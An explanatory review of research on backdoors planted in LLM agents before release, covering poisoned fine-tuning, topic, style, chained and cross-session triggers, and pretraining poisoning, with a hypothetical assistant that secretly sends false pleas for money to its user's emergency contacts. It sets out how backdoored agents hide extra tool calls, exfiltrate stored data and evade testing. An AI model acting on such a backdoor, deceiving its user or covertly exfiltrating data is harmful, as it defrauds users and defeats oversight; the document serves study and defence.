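# Backdoors planted in LLM agents before release, with a fraudulent personal assistant as the example

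## What a planted backdoor is, with a personal assistant as the example

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. An LLM agent is a language model that carries out a user's request in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished. Agents shop, look after servers, search company records and answer mail. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in an agent and that appears only under a condition they choose. The agent otherwise works as its users expect, so a backdoor can go unnoticed in testing and remain in the released agent.

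Backdoors predate LLM agents. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in image recognition, and later researchers planted backdoors that made language models mislabel a text or answer abusively on a certain topic. A backdoored agent can do more harm because it can also act, for example by deleting files, buying a product or writing to its user's family to ask for money. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of data theft by a backdoored agent, argues that backdoors are a greater threat in agents for this reason.

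### The loop of thought, action and observation

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free hour next week and offer it to a colleague. The assistant has to look at the calendar, find the colleague's address and write the message, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe this process in terms of ReAct, a common design in which the model writes out a piece of reasoning before each action. At step $i$ the model produces a thought and an action, which they write together as $ta_i$. The action is usually a tool call, a structured command that software then executes. The environment (here the calendar, the address book and the mail server) returns an observation $o_i$, and the next step begins:

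$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta\left(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}\right), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, and $ta_{<i}$ and $o_{<i}$ are the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions. It depends on the weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. $O$ is the environment. $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the same request can lead to different runs. The last step, $ta_N$, contains the answer that the user sees.

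All the text to the right of the bar is input to the model, whoever wrote it. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the environment returns. A stranger's email is therefore as much a part of the input as the user's own words. Each step is added to the history that later steps depend on, so one altered action can change the rest of the run.

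### Trigger and payload

The trigger is the condition that sets off the backdoor, and the payload is the action the agent then takes. In earlier work on language models, the trigger was often a rare word or odd phrase that only the attacker knew, so the attacker usually had to enter it. Agents allow many more kinds of trigger. Yang and colleagues built a shopping agent that favours one brand whenever a user asks for sneakers. In another version, the agent picks that brand whenever it appears in the search results, so the user's request contains no trigger. Ordinary customers would set off either version without knowing it, and Yang and colleagues argue that this extends the harm from whoever deployed the model to the public.

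Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish active attacks, in which the attacker types the trigger into the agent, from passive ones, in which the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will look, such as an invisible button on a web page. The trigger can also be a condition in the agent's environment, such as a directory that contains a certain file. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which gives that example, argues that this wide choice of triggers makes agent backdoors harder to detect than those in plain language models. In SilentCall, a 2026 experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues that *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes, the trigger is a date. The agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then adds a second tool call to the legitimate one. The second call sends out login credentials, and the agent's visible reply never mentions it. *Navigating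 the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, also covers attacks through images and other non-text input on agents that accept it.

A payload can take effect while the agent completes its task correctly. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that always uses one particular tool for translation and still returns a correct translation. Someone who checked only the agent's answers would find nothing wrong.

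Attackers usually put the link between trigger and payload into a model through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, task-specific set of examples. Developers fine-tune to turn a general language model into a competent agent. An attacker adds poisoned data to the set, consisting of examples in which the trigger appears and the agent responds with the payload. The training procedure treats these the same as the clean examples, so the model learns to reproduce both. The link is then stored in $\theta$, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

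### Attack success rate and clean performance

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the payload appears. Studies differ on what counts as an appearance. If an assistant sends fraudulent messages, researchers could count every attempt to call the messaging tool with such a message, or only the messages that somebody received. Wang and colleagues count a case when the agent performs the harmful operation the attacker designed.

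Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does ordinary tasks when no trigger is present. Wang and colleagues measure it with a "follow step ratio", the probability that the agent carries out a task's correct operations, not counting the attacker's operation.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model with about six billion parameters, on operating-system tasks. The agent ran the planted command in 85% of cases when the trigger was present and in none when it was absent. On clean tasks the follow step ratio was 61.2%, against 70.9% for the same model before the attack. They describe the values before and after the attack as close, and suggest that chance variation may explain the differences. A second fine-tuning method supports them, with 100% attack success and a clean ratio of 71.5%. A careful buyer might still notice the first method's drop of almost ten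 points, but only by comparing the model with the untouched version, which buyers rarely have. The conditions also favored the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack took no more than 500 malicious examples, but that these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

Neither number shows how often a backdoor would fire in daily use, because that depends on how common the trigger is. If the trigger occurs in a share $p$ of requests and the attack success rate is $s$, the payload appears in a share $ps$ of all requests. A tester who runs $n$ independent, ordinary requests will then see it at least once with probability

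$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

If $p$ is one request in a thousand and $s$ is 0.85 (both invented values), a hundred tests would expose the backdoor about 8% of the time. If the trigger is a future date, $p$ is zero until that day, and no number of ordinary tests before then will expose the backdoor.

### An assistant that asks for money

A hypothetical personal assistant reads its user's mail, calendar and contacts and can send messages in the user's name. Someone planted a backdoor in it before release. The trigger is a calendar entry for a trip abroad, and the payload is a false plea for money sent to the user's emergency contacts. The user asks the assistant only to find a free hour and write a note to a colleague.

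| Step | Ordinary run | Triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads next week's calendar, which shows a free hour on Tuesday | Reads next week's calendar, which shows the same free hour and a trip abroad |
| 2 | Looks up the colleague's address | Looks up the colleague's address and the emergency contacts |
| 3 | Sends the colleague the proposed time | Sends the colleague the proposed time |
| 4 | Tells the user that the message has gone out | Sends the emergency contacts a false plea for money |
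| 5 | | Tells the user that the message has gone out |

In the notation above, the trigger arrives in $o_1$, and the backdoor alters the actions from step 2 onwards. The user typed nothing unusual and receives the same true reply in both runs. The backdoor leaves traces in the folder of sent messages and in the tool calls, which the software around the model has to execute and can therefore record. Each extra call uses a tool that the assistant needs for legitimate work, so removing its ability to look up contacts or send messages would block this payload but leave the assistant of little use to its owner.

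Emergency contacts make good targets because the message comes from an account they know and a plea for urgent help discourages checking. People who commit this fraud today have to impersonate someone the victim knows. Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* describes how they pass for a grandchild by using cloned voices, faked phone numbers and personal details gathered from social media. A backdoored assistant would need none of that, since it writes from the real account. To counter such urgency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) advises the public to resist pressure to act quickly and to assess the situation before handing over money, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

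The FBI counted a little over $5 million in claimed losses to "grandparent" or "distress" scams in the United States in 2025, according to Money. This probably understates the total losses. The figure may cover only complaints that mention AI, because PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the same sum in an account of fraud linked to AI. Most victims also never complain to an authority. A US Federal Trade Commission report on fraud against older adults (FTC, 2025) cites a study in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that collects consumer complaints. The FTC's much larger total for 2025, $3.5 billion according to Quartz (2026), cannot replace the FBI's figure because it covers impostors of every kind, including those who pose as banks and government offices.

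The fraud is exposed as soon as one contact phones the user, and the planter still needs a way to collect the money without being traced. Scale might make up for these weaknesses, because the same backdoor goes out with every copy of the assistant and could activate for many users before the first complaints reach anyone able to act on them.

### Backdoors, prompt injection and poisoned memory

An assistant with no backdoor could send the same false plea because of prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction arrives in the input. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) calls the injection direct when the attacker addresses the model in conversation, and indirect when the attacker puts the instruction in a document or other source that the system will later process. An email that tells the assistant to write to the user's family for money would be an indirect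 injection. In the formula, the attacker supplies part of $q$ or of the observations and does not change $\theta$.

In a backdoor attack, the input contains only the trigger, which need not be an instruction or look like one. The trigger could be an innocent calendar entry for a trip. The model responds to it with a plea for money because it was trained to do so before release.

Experiments show the difference between a backdoor and an injected instruction. Wang and colleagues tested their triggers on their three models before planting anything in them, and the attack success rate was zero on all three tasks, since a trigger does nothing without the planted link. Injected instructions, however, work across models. Lupinacci and colleagues had no access to any model's weights and didn't tailor their prompts to a particular model. Of the 18 models they tested in July 2025, direct injection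 worked on 94.4%, and instructions hidden in a document that the agent retrieved worked on 83.3%. Both attacks were meant to make the agent install malware. A defender who suspects an injection can therefore look for the offending text in the input. If the problem is a backdoor, that search will probably find nothing, and the defender has to examine the model or watch what it does.

Poisoning an agent's memory is a third route. Many agents keep notes from past sessions or consult a store of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who can write to the store can leave text there that the agent will retrieve weeks later and treat as information, or even as an order. Lupinacci and colleagues note that this requires no access to the training data or the model's parameters. The assistant was sound when the supplier released it, and another user's copy, with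 a different memory, may be unaffected. But if the supplier ships the assistant with poisoned text already in its document store, the fault was present at release and counts as a backdoor.

Published papers do not always distinguish backdoors from prompt injections. Lupinacci and colleagues write that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks", and they call their experiment with poisoned documents a "RAG Backdoor Attack", although nobody had altered the models. Some attacks also combine the two methods. In the passive attacks of Wang and colleagues, the attacker plants a backdoor and puts a trigger for it on a web page, which looks much like an injection from the outside. Readers who see a success rate for "agent backdoors" should check whether the experimenters changed the agent or only what it read.

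### Who could plant one

An agent's supply chain is everything that goes into it before release, and everyone who supplies those things. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts as the model, its instructions and an interface, to which a developer may add a personality, tools, a knowledge base and a memory. Different suppliers have access to different parts.

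A data supplier writes or collects the examples that a developer uses to fine-tune a model. The supplier can alter the requests, thoughts and actions in those examples, but Yang and colleagues note that it cannot directly set the observations, because these come from the environment. The supplier also does not control what share of the fine-tuning data is poisoned, because the developer decides what other data to mix in.

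The publisher of a model has far more control, since it chooses all of the training and releases the finished weights. Wang and colleagues consider victims who use the published weights as they are and victims who fine-tune them first. The publisher does not need access to either kind of victim's systems. It only has to attract users who do not notice the backdoor, though the backdoor must also survive any fine-tuning, a property known as persistence.

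An agent developer joins a model to instructions, tools and permissions, and often fine-tunes it as well. A dishonest developer may not need to change the weights, because a standing instruction or a few lines of ordinary code can contain both the backdoor's condition and its action. Anyone who can inspect the code has a fair chance of finding such a backdoor. Users cannot inspect the code of an assistant that runs on the developer's servers, and He and colleagues mention a custom version of ChatGPT that asked its users for information and secretly passed it to a third party.

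An add-on's developer supplies a tool or module that the agent can call, along with a description that the agent and its users rely on to judge what it is for. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which covers agents that act in physical surroundings, describes how an attacker could install a malicious module. The attacker gives it a harmless-looking description and installs it during a routine update. The attacker also poisons a few of the worked examples that a language model uses when it writes programs for the agent. Those programs then call the module when a certain trigger appears in the agent's surroundings, and the module carries out the harmful action.

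One company can fill several of these roles. An honest company can also pass on a backdoor if it builds on a stranger's weights or fine-tunes on a stranger's data.

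## Experiments that plant a backdoor by fine-tuning an agent

Agents are usually fine-tuned on traces, whether the data is clean or poisoned. A trace records one task from the user's request to the final reply, including every thought, action and observation in between. Since 2024, several research groups have planted backdoors in agents in laboratory experiments to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, how reliably the trigger activates it and how well it stays hidden when the trigger is absent.

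### How poisoned fine-tuning works

Suppose an attacker has a few thousand traces in which an assistant arranges meetings. The attacker copies some of them, makes sure each copy contains the trigger, and rewrites the assistant's later actions to include the payload. The attacker then mixes the altered traces with clean ones and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. A dishonest data supplier can skip the fine-tuning, because the developer who receives the data will do it.

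Yang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\,ta^*)\sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta\left(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\ ta_{<i}^*,\ o_{<i}^*\right)\right]$$

The symbols are those of the agent loop in the previous section. $D^*$ is the set of poisoned traces, an asterisk marks anything that belongs to such a trace, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The product is the probability that the model produces every thought and action in a trace in order. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the model as likely as possible to act as the agent does in the poisoned traces. The observations appear only to the right of the bar, so the model learns to respond to them rather than produce them.

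In practice, training software works with the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per step. Each step is then a small lesson of its own: given this history, take this action. Many steps of a poisoned trace can teach perfectly normal behaviour. If the payload begins after step $j$, the product splits into two parts:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta\left(ta_i\mid\cdots\right)\ \times\ \prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta\left(\widehat{ta}_i\mid\cdots\right)$$

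The hats mark the altered steps. In the running example, the trip abroad appears in $o_1$, so $j=1$. The model learns to read the calendar as usual and depart from the task only afterwards.

This objective covers only the poisoned traces, but the clean ones matter just as much to the attacker. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, put both into a single quantity for training to minimise:

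$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),y^t)\right]$$

$f$ is the model's output, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the desired one. A clean input $x$ is paired with a normal response $y$, and a triggered input $\hat{x}$ with a response $y^t$ that contains the payload. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the poisoned examples.

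A model that always produced the payload would make the second term small but the first large, and one that never produced it would do the reverse. To make both terms small, the model has to tell the two kinds of input apart, and the trigger separates them most reliably. Training on the clean examples hides the backdoor because it penalises the payload wherever the trigger is absent. It also keeps the agent good at its ordinary work, without which nobody would adopt it.

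How precisely the model learns the trigger depends on which clean examples it sees. If every poisoned trace concerned travel and every clean one concerned cooking, the assistant might learn to send its plea whenever anyone mentioned a holiday. Attackers can prevent this by adding near misses, which are clean examples that resemble the triggered ones except for the trigger. Most of the later experiments include some form of near miss.

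### Two demonstrations from 2024

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three open models with about 6, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used three tasks (running commands on a computer, navigating websites and shopping online) and two fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a model's weights. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and method, the agent performed the planted operation in 85% to 100% of cases when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

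The computer task used an active trigger, an innocuous phrase that the attacker added to an ordinary request. The agent then downloaded and ran a malicious program before it started on the request. The two web tasks used passive triggers, which were in the web pages. The web-navigation agent clicked an invisible button, and the shopping agent bought a particular product whenever a page listed it. Passive triggers suit an attack on a personal assistant better, because strangers cannot type requests into it but can send its owner emails and calendar invitations.

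Some of these backdoors disrupted the task enough for a user to notice. One version of the computer agent carried out 36.6% of the correct steps when triggered, compared with 61.2% on clean requests. The shopping agents stayed above 90% in triggered runs.

Wang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments, a share that only someone who controls the whole training set can count on. They also tested smaller shares on their smallest model. With 20% of the data poisoned, one fine-tuning method still produced 100% attack success on all three tasks. With the other method, the success rate fell to 35% on the computer task but stayed at 86% for shopping and 91% for web navigation.

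They report the share of poisoned examples inconsistently. When they compare different shares, they repeat the results of the main experiments under the label "100%". The label may mean 100% of the poisoned examples they had prepared, not 100% of the training set.

The tests were probably small as well. Every success rate on the computer task is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests about twenty test cases. If so, the perfect record on clean requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that misfired on 14% of clean requests would still have about a 5% chance of handling twenty of them without misfiring.

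Yang and colleagues used far less poisoned data. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on traces from six agent tasks, including about 350 traces of online shopping. They used GPT-4 to write as many as 50 poisoned traces for each version of a backdoor that makes the agent favour one brand of sneakers. The trigger was either in the user's request or in the search results, depending on the version. They tested each version on 100 requests and counted a success when the agent's thoughts and actions showed the planted behaviour.

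| Poisoned traces | Share of shopping traces | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in an observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the top row comes from a clean agent that sometimes chose the brand on its merits. Compared with that baseline, five poisoned traces had little effect when the trigger was in an observation, but ten had a large effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent learns a trigger more easily in a request than in an observation. A likely reason is that a request is short and always comes first, whereas a page of search results is long and varied.

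Fifty traces were 2.6% of the whole training set. A supplier of a small part of a developer's data could plausibly reach that share, which makes this result more worrying than the higher success rates Wang and colleagues reported.

The poisoned agents remained competent at other things. To separate the effect of the poison from the effect of extra training data, Yang and colleagues also trained a model on 50 additional clean traces. Success at household tasks in a simulated home fell from 86% to 80% with the clean traces and to 82% with the request-triggered poison, so the poison itself did no visible harm there. The score for how well a sneaker purchase matched the request did drop, from 65 to 48 when the trigger was in the request and from 64 to 40 when it was in the results, so customers would have received worse shoes without seeing any sign of a malfunction.

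### Changing only the intermediate steps

In both shopping attacks, the outcome reveals the backdoor to anyone who checks what the agent bought. The agent that returns correct translations through a planted choice of tool is an example of a third form, which Yang and colleagues call Thought-Attack. The objective pairs altered steps with an unaltered ending:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta\left(\widehat{ta}_i\mid\cdots\right)\ \times\ \pi_\theta\left(ta_N\mid\cdots\right)$$

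The experiment used about 4,000 tool-use traces, including 80 for translation. Three tools could translate, and one of them was the target. One measure of success was how often the agent used only the target tool, and the other was how often it used that tool at least once. The second measure matters if the tool's owner wants to eavesdrop, since one call is enough to pass on the text. The agent chose the target tool more often as that tool's share of the 80 translation traces rose, and it completed about as many tasks as a clean agent.

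Each poisoned trace in this experiment was an accurate, existing record of a successful translation. The experimenters poisoned the data only by choosing which records to include. A reviewer who read the traces one at a time would have approved them all. To spot the bias, the reviewer would have to notice that one tool appeared far more often than its competitors, and even that could have an innocent explanation.

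All three forms have counterparts in a personal assistant.

| Form | Where the trigger is | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | In the user's request | The user asks for a flight. The assistant sends the false plea to the emergency contacts and reports that the booking failed. |
| Observation-Attack | In something the assistant reads | The user asks for a free hour. The assistant finds a trip abroad in the calendar, abandons the task and sends the plea. |
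| Thought-Attack | In the request, as tested | The user asks for a note to a colleague. The assistant sends it correctly, but through a messaging service that the attacker runs and can read. |

In the running example, the assistant's trigger arrives in an observation, as in Observation-Attack, and its final reply to the user is true, as in Thought-Attack. Yang and colleagues tested these two features separately, and their payloads only changed choices the agent already had to make, such as which shoe to buy or which translator to use. The assistant's plea for money is an action the task doesn't call for, so it is closer to the malicious download in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

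### Topics as triggers, and the theft of stored user data

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built Back-Reveal, a backdoor to steal the information a personal assistant has stored about its owner. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist for some group of users, such as people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. Users download the model and run it with two common tools, one that looks up what the assistant has stored about them and one that searches the web.

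The trigger is one to five ordinary words from the specialist's field, which can appear anywhere in a question. A carer would sooner or later set off the backdoor just by asking for help. The agent then looks up the user's stored details, encodes them and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search. It can also run a genuine search at the same time, and the user still gets a helpful answer.

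Zhang and Pei tested backdoors in three fields (live streaming, care for people with Alzheimer's and the study of AI) on three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. For each trigger, they generated 2,500 poisoned examples in varied wording and mixed in matched clean examples without the trigger words. They ran the agents' calls in a closed test environment with invented user data, and counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the memory lookup and then the outgoing request. Across 1,000 triggered questions per configuration, the attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. Longer triggers worked slightly better.

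This attack requires far more control than a data supplier has. In the shopping experiments, fifty poisoned traces were enough to plant the brand preference. Zhang and Pei used 2,500 examples for each trigger and adjusted all of the model's weights, which only someone who publishes the finished model can do. They also point out that closed services are less exposed if they restrict where their tools may connect. The risk is greatest for people who run a stranger's model on their own machines.

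Each model answered 5,000 general questions to test how often the backdoor misfired. Backdoors with one-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the questions, and those with longer triggers on at most 0.3%. If misfires are independent, a tester who runs 100 ordinary requests has about a 70% chance of causing at least one misfire when the rate is 1.2%, and about a 26% chance when it is 0.3%. To notice it, the tester has to examine the tool calls, because the answers look normal.

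The misfire rates are also weak evidence of how often the backdoor would misfire for the people most likely to use the model. The 5,000 questions came from a general collection of instructions, and few would have concerned dementia care or streaming software. The model's real users, such as carers, would regularly ask questions that contain only one of two trigger words, and those questions would be a much harder test of precision.

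Zhang and Pei also argue that a conversation lets the attacker steal more. The attacker's server can answer the disguised search with a relevant text that leads the assistant to ask its user for more details. Only 27% to 40% of texts with blunt instructions got through the full set of software that ranks and filters search results, compared with 81% to 87% of texts in which the attacker worked the hint into factual prose.

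They calculated the total loss rather than measuring it, combining the trigger's success rate with the share of texts that got past the filters. Assuming a cooperative user who keeps answering, they estimate that the attacker would collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns. If there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger stays active, the estimate drops to 2.6. Their printed formula gives lower values than they report, with between five and six details for the fully cooperative user. The calculation supports the claim that longer conversations leak more, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

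Back-Reveal's payload, like the fraudulent assistant's, consists of two tool calls, one that reads private information and one that sends something out. Back-Reveal sends stored details to a server, while the fraudulent assistant would look up emergency contacts and send them a message. The fraudulent assistant's calls don't look harder for a model to learn, but Zhang and Pei did not test them.

### Writing style as a trigger

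A topic trigger activates the backdoor whenever a user raises the topic. An attacker who wants to choose the moment or the victim needs a trigger they can send from outside. Wei and colleagues propose using writing style as the trigger. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model that a company uses to process incoming mail, support tickets or documents. The attacker later sends the company a message with sentences in the chosen style, such as that of the Bible or a legal text. The message makes sense and contains no odd words, so a person reading it would have little reason to be suspicious.

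Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 500 general instructions, at a poisoning rate of 20%. A language model rewrote the text in each style. The payload was a sentence directing readers to a website, which the backdoored model inserts into an otherwise normal answer. An attack counted as successful if the sentence appeared.

Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data often failed to plant the backdoor. On Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the trigger based on poetry worked in 10.5% of cases and the one based on legal language in 2%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, because the payload is a small part of a long response and contributes little to the loss, so training mostly affects the rest. They added two terms to the objective. One rewards the payload when the trigger is present, and the other penalises it when the trigger is absent.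 The rates rose to 73.5% for poetry and 63% for legal language. Only someone who runs the training can add such terms. On this evidence, an attacker who only supplies poisoned data would often fail with a trigger as subtle as style.

They then tested the finished models on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text the fine-tuning data didn't include. Biblical style set off the payload in at least 97% of cases on all four models, and the payload appeared in at most 2.5% of untriggered tickets. Legal style was much less precise. On Llama 3.1 it set off the payload in 90% of triggered tickets, but the payload also appeared in 73.5% of untriggered ones, perhaps because many support tickets already sound formal. A company would notice a model that advertised a strange website in most of its replies.

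This is good evidence that a model can learn a style as a trigger and still respond to it in a new setting. It applies less directly to the assistant because Wei and colleagues tested support tickets, though they describe email as one route by which a trigger might arrive. Their payload was also a sentence in a reply, which a person might read before sending, rather than a tool call that software executes at once. An assistant that sent pleas for money whenever its owner received a letter in biblical prose would need the style trigger and the tool call to work together.

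### Backdoors that need several steps or sessions

The backdoors described so far respond to a single condition. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to require several conditions in a fixed order. The first trigger is in the user's request, and each later one is text that the agent encounters only after taking the previous malicious action. In a simulated shop, the chain led the agent to buy the most expensive item instead of the one requested. The training data included many examples in which a trigger was absent or came too early and the agent returned to its proper task. On four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each of the three steps succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases. At the second and third steps, incomplete chains set off a malicious action in at most 4% of cases, and usually in none. However, the first trigger works alone, so a tester who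 happened to put it in a request would see the first malicious action.

The near misses also taught the agents to recover from unexpected events, which might help such a model to spread. One model's score in the ordinary shop rose from 0.38 to 0.68, compared with 0.56 after fine-tuning on clean data alone. Qiu and colleagues present this as a paradox in which a backdoor makes agents more robust, but only the two models already trained on shopping tasks did better than with clean fine-tuning, while the other two did worse. The results for a fifth model, which works from images, are unclear because the summary table gives 100% success on the third step and the detailed table gives 75%.

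Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, extended the sequence over separate sessions. Their agent starts each session with no record of earlier conversations, but it has a memory that it can write to and that the software shows it every time. After a single trigger, the backdoored agent notes in this memory how far the attack has got. They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device that changes state in response to its input:

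$$(s,\sigma)\mapsto\left(\delta(s,\sigma),\ \lambda(s,\sigma)\right)$$

The state $s$ is the stage that the attack has reached, and $\sigma$ is what the agent finds in the current session, such as its available tools. The function $\delta$ gives the next stage, and $\lambda$ gives the action to take now. Dai and colleagues treated each of these transitions as a small backdoor and trained it into the model on traces of single sessions, so no training example contained a complete attack. At run time, the notes in the agent's memory linked the transitions into a complete attack.

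In the main test, the agent had to copy private information in one session and send it out in another, because the tools for the two jobs were never available together. When a necessary tool was missing, the agent had to wait. It completed the whole five-session sequence correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of triggered episodes, depending on the model. In OpenClaw, publicly available software for running agents with a lasting memory, the rate was 85% for both models tested. Success rates ranged from 26% to 91% on a more complicated sequence, in which the agent had to go back and collect newer data. When the experimenters left out the training for one transition in the sequence, that transition failed every time, while the others mostly still worked.

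An assistant with such a backdoor could note a planned trip in March, collect the emergency contacts in April and send the plea in May, when the owner is on a plane and cannot answer the phone. Rules against combining sensitive tools within one session would not stop it. However, anyone who reads the assistant's memory can find the notes it keeps there. The backdoored agents also acted without the trigger more often than the simpler ones did. They took some step of the planted sequence in up to 7.3% of these episodes in the main test and up to 10% in OpenClaw, though they rarely attempted the final step.

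### Small models, simulated tools and chosen tests

The largest model these groups fine-tuned had 20 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say they stopped at 13 billion because of the cost of training, and they warn that larger models might behave differently. Within the tested range, larger models were not clearly more resistant. In the main cross-session test, the 14-billion-parameter version of one model completed the sequence more often than the 7-billion version, at 88% against 71.7%, although the two tied in OpenClaw. In the data-theft experiments, the 20-billion model was slightly easier to trigger than the 7-billion one. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with hidden instructions, but did not fine-tune them. These results therefore give no direct evidence about fine-tuned backdoors in the largest commercial models. They apply most directly to small open models, which many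 people download and which a stranger can easily alter and republish.

The experiments also simplified the tools. The shopping agents bought from a simulated shop. Dai and colleagues had a language model invent many of the tools' replies and fixed the rest in advance, and they say that nobody has yet systematically tested how well such an attack would work in a noisy real environment. The success rates therefore mostly measure what the agent tried to do. A real messaging service might ask the user for confirmation, limit the number of messages or flag a suspicious text, any of which could stop a plea that researchers would count as sent in the laboratory. None of the agents in these experiments wrote to a user's contacts, so the case that a fraudulent assistant is feasible rests on its resemblance to the payloads they did carry out, such as a purchase, a download and the theft of stored details.

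The experimenters also chose the test conditions for their own attacks. Wang and colleagues took their training and test cases from the same collection. Yang and colleagues removed test requests for which the favoured brand did not appear in the search results, since the attack could not have worked there. Dai and colleagues typed the trigger into the first request and arranged the sessions so that every necessary tool became available in time. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a model can learn a backdoor at all, but the reported rates apply only once the trigger has appeared and every other condition of the attack is met.

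## Experiments that plant a backdoor elsewhere on the way to release

Fine-tuning is only one stage in making an agent. The developer first trains a language model on a vast collection of text and gathers records of agents at work. After fine-tuning, someone usually compresses the model, packages it with the files it needs to run, and gives it add-ons and a memory. Researchers have planted backdoors at each of these stages, and some of the attacks need no access to the developer's systems.

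### Poisoned text on the public web

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word of text that comes largely from the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor at this stage without any contact with the developer. However, the developer then trains the model further to make it an assistant that follows instructions and calls tools, and this post-training might erase the backdoor.

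Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean post-training. Using the openly published Qwen3 design, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then post-trained each model in three clean stages, first on about 140,000 worked examples, then on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 tasks that software could check. The resulting models were command-line agents, which turn a request such as "find the files that changed this week" into a command for the computer to execute.

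The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to memorise only this command, and the attacker can replace the program at any time, even years after the agent's release. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's output contained the command. They did not run the commands, but had another language model examine a sample of those from the more successful attacks, and it judged that at least 93% would have worked.

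The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a chosen company. Employees of that company would type such paths in the course of their work, so the attacker would not need to do anything after publishing the poisoned text.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is a transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. An attacker cannot know how a developer will later lay out conversations for the model, so Hu and colleagues used 32 public layouts and left out the one their own agents would use. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note on a software update, which states as fact that the trigger calls for the payload.

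| Trigger and kind of document | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, declaration | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, declaration | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. The three columns headed only by a model size give the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. The last column gives the share of all attempts that produced it.

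Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. They are also harder to filter out, because a note about a software update looks more ordinary in a collection of web pages than a conversation containing a planted command does. Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test directly. Demonstrations may teach the model a habit of response that the clean conversations in post-training replace, while declarations may teach it a supposed fact that nothing in post-training contradicts.

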